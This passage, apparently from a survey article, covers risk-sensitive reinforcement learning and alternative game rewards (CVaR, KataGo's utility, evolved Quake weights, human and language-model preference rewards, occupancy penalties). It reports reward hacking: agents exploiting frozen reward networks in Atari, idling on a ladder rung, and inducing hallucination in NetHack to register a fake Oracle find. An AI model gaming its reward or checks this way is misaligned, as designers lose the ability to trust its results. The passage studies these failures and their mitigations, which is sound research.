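Lim and Malik proved that the usual method can fail to find the best policy for either quantity, even when that policy needs no memory. In one task, each of three decisions was a choice between a reward averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a steadier reward averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over the whole task, the riskier reward was the better choice at every step for α above about 0.63. But the usual method chose the steadier reward in the last decision once α fell below about 0.83, because it evaluated that decision on its own.

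Some researchers had accepted this compromise openly. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* that the best CVaR policy depends on the rewards so far, but for simplicity they look for one that ignores them. They expected such a policy to be suboptimal but usually good, and report that it performed well in their experiments. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) choose actions by a weighted sum of the average return and the average of its lower tail. They concede that this isn't exactly equivalent to their stated aim, a high average return with a limited chance of falling below a minimum.

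Zhou and colleagues solve this by letting the policy depend on the full history of the game. Lim and Malik's agent tracks only a running target. It takes the initial target from its estimated distribution of returns, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and adjusts the remainder for discounting. At each step, it picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the remaining target. Lim and Malik proved that this works if the agent already has the right distributions and the best policy needs no memory, but they did not prove that training always finds those distributions.

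They tested it in Asterix, one of the two games where Dabney and colleagues' method had done well. They trained each agent for 30 million steps on each of three random seeds, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the worst quarter of games as the target. Over 100 test games per seed, the new method's returns varied less than those of the other methods, and its worst quarter was better overall. The usual risk-averse method did worse than the risk-neutral agent, both on average and in its worst quarter.

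The two results for Asterix don't necessarily conflict. The two papers used different CVaR levels, and Dabney and colleagues compared game scores, while Lim and Malik compared discounted returns from the start of the game. Lim and Malik point out that this discounting gives the opening far more weight than later stages. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could avoid bad openings and still die often in the second minute. They also caution that longer training might change the outcome.

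### Paying for progress towards a target

When the agent tracks the target in Bäuerle and Ott's version, it gets no reward until the end, when the software counts the shortfall. This delays feedback. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows a further problem. If a program keeps its value estimates within fixed bounds, as practical methods tend to, the only stable solution is an estimate of zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing between actions.

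Their answer is to pay the agent during the game for reducing the shortfall. If *s* is the number of points still missing and *r* the points just earned, the new reward is

$$\max(s,0) - \max(s-r,0).$$

Suppose the target is 10 and there is no discounting. The first 6 points earn a reward of 6 and leave a shortfall of 4. The next 6 points earn only 4, and any further points earn nothing. If the agent's score then falls back below 10, it receives a negative reward. Over a game, the rewards add up to the final score or the target, whichever is lower. With discounting, the software divides the remaining shortfall by γ after each step.

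Muni and colleagues prove that learning with this reward has a single stable solution, which gives the best possible CVaR. The shortfall can take any value, so their algorithms round it to points on a grid. The researchers also prove limits on the error this rounding causes. One training run covers every starting target on the grid, so a designer can choose the level of caution afterwards.

Under this formula, a CVaR agent gains nothing from points above the target, so it won't risk dying for them. Every point below the target counts in full, so the agent is risk-neutral, like any other score-maximiser, when it compares gambles that can't take it past the target.

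### Low scores and deaths

All these objectives use a game's score to measure how well it went. Théate and Ernst say that they assume risk lies in the worst returns, and that risk is hard to define in general because it depends on the problem. When the risk is death, their assumption holds only if dying makes the score low.

Suppose safe play always ends with 100 points. The agent can instead try for 130, with a 15% risk of death. In one version of the game, the danger comes before the prize, so an agent that dies ends with only 10 points. In another, the danger comes late, and an agent that dies keeps 110.

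| Choice | Average score | Average of the worst quarter | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe play | 100 | 100 | none |
| Gamble, early danger | 112 | 58 | 15% |
| Gamble, late danger | 127 | 118 | 15% |

A risk-neutral agent gambles in both versions. An agent that maximises CVaR, here the average score over the worst quarter of games, refuses to gamble when the danger is early but gambles when it is late, although gambling is equally likely to kill it in either version. CVaR appeared to protect against death in the doubling game only because death wiped out the score, whereas most arcade games let a dead player keep the points already earned.

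A death penalty can fix this, and it can be smaller with CVaR. In the version with late danger, a risk-neutral agent gives up the gamble only if dying deducts more than 180 points. The CVaR agent gives it up if dying deducts more than 30, because deaths make up 60% of its worst quarter of games but only 15% of all games.

Rare deaths are harder to discourage with CVaR. Averaging over the worst fraction α of games can give a death at most 1/α times its normal weight, so using the worst quarter multiplies that weight by at most four. To lower the break-even risk in the running example from 10% to 0.1%, α would have to be 0.01. Only one game in a hundred would then count towards the objective, and an agent early in training would learn little about how to do well from its worst games. Muni and colleagues mention both problems, inefficient use of data and "blindness to success", in methods that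 adjust a policy directly to improve its CVaR.

Risk aversion can cause deaths that a risk-neutral agent would avoid. Suppose careful play always keeps the character alive and scores 50 points in half of all games and 250 in the other half. Jumping off a ledge always scores 100 points and kills the character. The risk-neutral agent plays carefully because careful play averages 150 points. The CVaR agent jumps in every game because it evaluates careful play by its bad games, which score only 50. An agent that maximises its worst possible score also jumps, as does one with a variance penalty of *k* = 0.01. To stop the CVaR agent from jumping, the designer would have to deduct more than 50 points per death, while the risk-neutral agent needs no penalty.

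## Replacing the score with another measure of success

A risk-averse agent still values points, so it may jump off a ledge for a guaranteed 100 points. Designers can instead reward winning, or play that a person or a language model approves of. They can also keep the score as the reward but constrain the agent to play much like a player whose behaviour is already acceptable. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by scores and wins. Only one of the experiments below, in NetHack, compared how long the agents lived.

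### A small win or a large one

In Go, two players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves by their estimated chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory. When such a program is slightly ahead, it can play a quiet move or invade its opponent's territory.

| Move | Possible results | Chance of winning | Average margin | KataGo's utility |
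|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 98% win by 2, 2% lose by 2 | 98% | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| Invasion | 80% win by 30, 20% lose by 20 | 80% | 20 | 0.75 |

An agent rewarded for winning rather than for its score margin plays the quiet move instead of invading, because a bigger lead does not increase its reward. The agent rewarded for margin invades and loses ten times as often.

The last column applies the formula of KataGo, a later program that values both. For a final margin *x*, its utility on a full-sized board is

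$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + 0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{19}\right),$$

where *x*₀ is the margin the program currently expects (2 in the table). The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second flattens out as the margin grows. Near the expected margin, ten extra points are worth as much as 6 percentage points of winning chance, but a hundred extra points are worth only about 18.

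*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which describes KataGo, notes that most other Go programs trained by self-play put no value on the margin of victory. KataGo does value it, partly because people use the program to analyse their own games, and a program rewarded only for winning does not favour a good move over a sloppy one that also wins. The margin also lets KataGo learn from positions where the winner is no longer in doubt.

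Rewarding victory doesn't always make an agent cautious. A Go program that is losing should choose a wild move with a 15% chance of winning over a solid one with a 5% chance, even if it loses by many more points when the wild move fails.

The same applies to a game with one life. If the only reward is 1 for winning, and future rewards are not discounted, the value of a position is the chance *v* of winning from there. A detour that would raise this chance to *v*′ is worthwhile as long as the risk of dying on the way is below

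$$1 - \frac{v}{v'}.$$

An agent that maximises its chance of winning becomes more careful as it approaches victory, whereas a score-maximising agent may become less careful. A weak character with a 2% chance of winning should accept up to a 33% risk of death for armour that would raise its chance to 3% if it survives, while a strong character should accept at most a 1.1% risk to go from 90% to 91%.

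### Too few wins to learn from

A reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise suits Go. When a program plays itself, every game has a winner, usually within a few hundred moves, so every game shows which side's play did better. An agent new to NetHack loses every game. It gets 0 whether it starves on the first level or dies halfway to the Amulet, so it doesn't learn to prefer one to the other.

Agents reach even much easier goals than victory too rarely to learn from them. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave agents a reward of 50 for entering the third level of the dungeon and nothing before that. Agents trained on this reward alone never reached that level. Küttler's monks, trained on the score, had got deeper because the score rewarded them for every new level.

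Discounting makes a distant victory nearly worthless, even to an agent that knows how to win. GPT-6 Astra's winning game took 37,140 turns. With one decision per turn, a victory that far away is worth about 2% of its undiscounted value at the start of the game if γ = 0.9999, and effectively zero if γ = 0.99.

### Evolving the value of each event

A designer can keep rewards for smaller events and use victories to decide how much each event should count. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to the capture-the-flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents, which is like taking a life in other games. A tagged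 player drops the flag and returns to base after a delay.

Quake's points system gives 6 points for capturing the flag, 1 for picking it up, and 1 or 2 for tagging an opponent. Players lose no points for being tagged. Jaderberg and colleagues replaced these values with weights on 13 events and gave each of 30 agents its own set. The starting weights were random in size but had sensible signs, so being tagged began as a penalty.

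Each agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its own weighted reward. In a slower process running alongside this, the software used match results to estimate how likely each agent was to beat another. An agent that did badly in this comparison copied the better agent's network and reward weights, and the software then raised or lowered some of the copied weights by 20%. Over about 450,000 games, reward weights that led to victories spread through the population.

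This arrangement compensates for the agents' short horizon. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and made fifteen decisions per second, so they looked less than seven seconds ahead. But the weights were selected based on who won after five minutes. If being tagged made agents more likely to lose, those with a larger penalty for it would win more often and pass that penalty on.

An agent rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing. An agent rewarded with Quake's own points improved but levelled off below strong human players. The full system, which used evolved reward weights, clearly surpassed them, but it also had a more elaborate memory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A test without opponents comes closer to isolating it. Pairs of agents trained in a population on Quake's points captured 14 flags per match, pairs with evolved weights and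 the same simpler memory captured 23, and pairs with evolved weights and the elaborate memory captured 37.

That test had no opponents to tag the agents, so it doesn't show whether they were cautious. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the reward for picking up the flag shrank during training, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. They compared the agents by wins and captures, not by how often opponents tagged them. In any case, the method would find the penalty for being tagged that wins the most matches, and that penalty could be small in a game where tagged players soon return.

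### People who compare clips

Evolving the weights requires a countable victory. When the aim is harder to define, people can judge the play instead. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns a reward function from these choices, and the agent trains on its output. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the method assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

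$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If two clips have totals of 3 and 1, for example, the first has an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's choices. People needed three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of skilled play and used up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They tested agents on nine Atari games, hiding the score and the loss of lives from them. In most experiments, a program compared the clips and chose the one with more points. Except in Pong, it also applied a penalty at the end of each game, so its choices depended on more than the score.

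In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that the human annotator penalised death while the Atari score did not. This is direct evidence that people can supply the penalty the score lacks, even from clips lasting 1.7 seconds. But they evaluated their agents by score, so this penalty counted as misalignment in their results. The misalignment and labelling mistakes were both reasons why human feedback failed in that game while simulated feedback succeeded. The researchers didn't report whether the agents trained on human choices died less.

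Human feedback worked better than simulated feedback only in Beamrider, and was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The human judges tried to encourage promising behaviour, such as exploring in a particular direction, but the agents got stuck repeating it.

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward networks from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the new agents had found behaviour whose reward the network overestimated. This exploitation persisted only when the networks were frozen. When people kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common.

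### The agent on the ladder

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a ladder on the way to a key. One agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains this as a confusion between reward and value. A person who sees the agent reach the top of the ladder approves because the key is now close. The reward network is trained on that approval and learns to reward the agent for being on the top rung. The agent can collect this reward repeatedly by staying there, whereas getting the key leads to the end of the level, after which it can collect no more reward.

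They reduce the problem to three states. In the ordinary state, the agent earns 0 and has a small chance ε at each step of moving to a halfway state, which earns −1. From there, it can stay or move to the goal, which earns a large reward *M* and returns the agent to the ordinary state.

Take *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the halfway state 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns 1.03 per step and staying halfway earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, has this effect once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

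Unlike the agent that dies for points, the agent waiting on the ladder is safe but useless. The same confusion of future prospects with reward may even discourage dying. A judge dislikes a clip in which the player dies because the player can no longer achieve anything, and a network that records this as a low reward has in effect learned a penalty for dying. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to wait on the ladder.

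### A language model reads the messages

NetHack prints short messages such as "You kill the newt!" on 10–20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2, a language model, to compare pairs of these messages and choose the one that showed better play. They trained a reward network on half a million pairs, then used the network's output to train a separate agent to play the game.

Their agents differed only in their reward. One received the game score, one received the learned reward, and one received both.

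| Reward | Score | Style of play |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | lowest | hurried down the dungeon while still weak |
| Learned reward | higher | killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer |
| Both | highest | fought well, but went deeper and died sooner than with the learned reward alone |

Adding the score to a reward that had produced long-lived agents made them earn more points but die sooner. This is unusually direct evidence of how a score reward affects survival. Klissarov and colleagues call the result the best of both worlds, which is accurate if the goal is points rather than survival.

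The agent trained on score also scored lower than one trained without it. A longer-lived policy would have earned more points, so by the test described earlier, the first agent's early deaths were at least partly a failure of learning.

The language model's prompt instructed it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or descending, but included no instruction to value survival. The reward network could not respond to a character's health, because its only input was the messages. The software also discarded the lower half of the reward values, which removed most of the possible penalties.

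A more likely reason for the longer lives is that the learned reward gave agents more to gain by surviving. A living character could earn rewards by opening doors, finding hidden passages and winning fights. The software also divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. A second identical message was worth an eighth as much as the first, so an agent gained little by repeatedly killing newts.

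The agents also differed in how often they killed the pet that accompanies each character. The agent trained on score did so in 99.4% of games, because killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking later kills. The agent trained on the learned reward did so in 33.4%, although this figure varied widely between training runs.

### Hallucinating success

Klissarov and colleagues also gave their agents a task whose only reward was for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the learned reward added, the agents succeeded in about 30% of games, but they almost never left the first level.

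The agents had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, for a monster called a yellow mold. They killed it and ate its corpse, which made the character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. The agents then found a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first, until it happened to look like the Oracle. The software checked only what appeared on the screen, so it recorded a success.

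Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection and describe the agent as feigning success. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, since it received the reward whenever the right symbol was next to it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. With the learned reward added, agents learned to survive for thousands of turns and used that skill to exploit a loophole in the task reward. An agent can therefore be very good at staying alive and still pursue the wrong goal.

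When the researchers required the character to be sober, the agents still found the real Oracle, but less often. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning also led agents to go down and look for the Oracle as intended. A designer could hardly have predicted from the prompts which one would produce the trick.

Researchers can also deliberately steer an agent with prompts. Asking the language model to favour gold raised the gold collected by 106%, and asking it to favour combat raised kills by 150%. Klissarov and colleagues didn't try asking it to favour survival.

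A later paper, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), measured NetHack play only by score. It tested several ways of getting rewards from a language model, including having it write the reward function as code or rate each situation with a number. Having it compare pairs worked best overall. The learned rewards resembled the value estimates of trained agents, and more closely as those agents improved. This makes learning faster, because an agent gets credit for a useful step straight away, but the same confusion of reward with value kept the agent on the ladder.

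### Staying close to a known player

All these rewards are still proxies, and an agent may find behaviour that nobody considered when choosing them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions of a particular reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy.

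Laidlaw (2025) said in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the reference may be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward. For a game score, that would be human play. Among people trying to finish a boat race, hitting more targets probably correlates with racing well. The correlation no longer holds when an agent stays in a lagoon where no racer would linger.

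The remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving familiar territory. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps discounted. The agent maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Suppose the reference player spends 1% of its time on the top rung of the ladder. The penalty is about 0.1λ for an otherwise similar agent that spends 2% of its time there, and almost 10λ for an agent that never leaves. The required λ depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and is zero for a perfect proxy.

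Chatbot developers commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty can miss the problem in long tasks, because many slightly unusual choices can lead to a very unusual situation. They tested both penalties, mostly on the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

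| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, new penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The new penalty turned large losses into gains over the reference in all four tasks. However, these results use the best λ tested, and picking it required the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. None of the tasks was a commercial video game, and the results don't include deaths.

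A score may also be a weak proxy by this definition when survival matters greatly. Suppose the reference player earns one point every ten decisions and dies once every 10,000, and that scoring and dying are unrelated. If the designer values a life at 10 points, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.95. At 990 points, it falls to 0.03, because the rare deaths then account for nearly all the variation in true reward. The score alone might then give the agent little guidance towards what the designer wants.

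The results also depend heavily on how the reference player behaves. If it dies in 60% of its games, an agent that dies in 55% may have improved on it, in which case the agent does not count as hacking the reward. With such a reckless reference player, the penalty discourages caution. Suppose the reckless player spends 10% of its time retreating or healing, and a careful agent would spend 50%. The careful agent receives a penalty of 1.3λ for the difference, while an agent that copies the reckless player receives none.

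Laidlaw and colleagues object that limiting an agent's behaviour only replaces the difficulty of writing a reward with the difficulty of writing the limits. Their own method has a similar problem, because it needs a good reference policy. For NetHack, recordings of people who won would be a better reference than an agent trained on score. If the reference agent always died on the early levels, any policy that survived to reach the later ones would incur an infinite penalty, because the reference never visits them.
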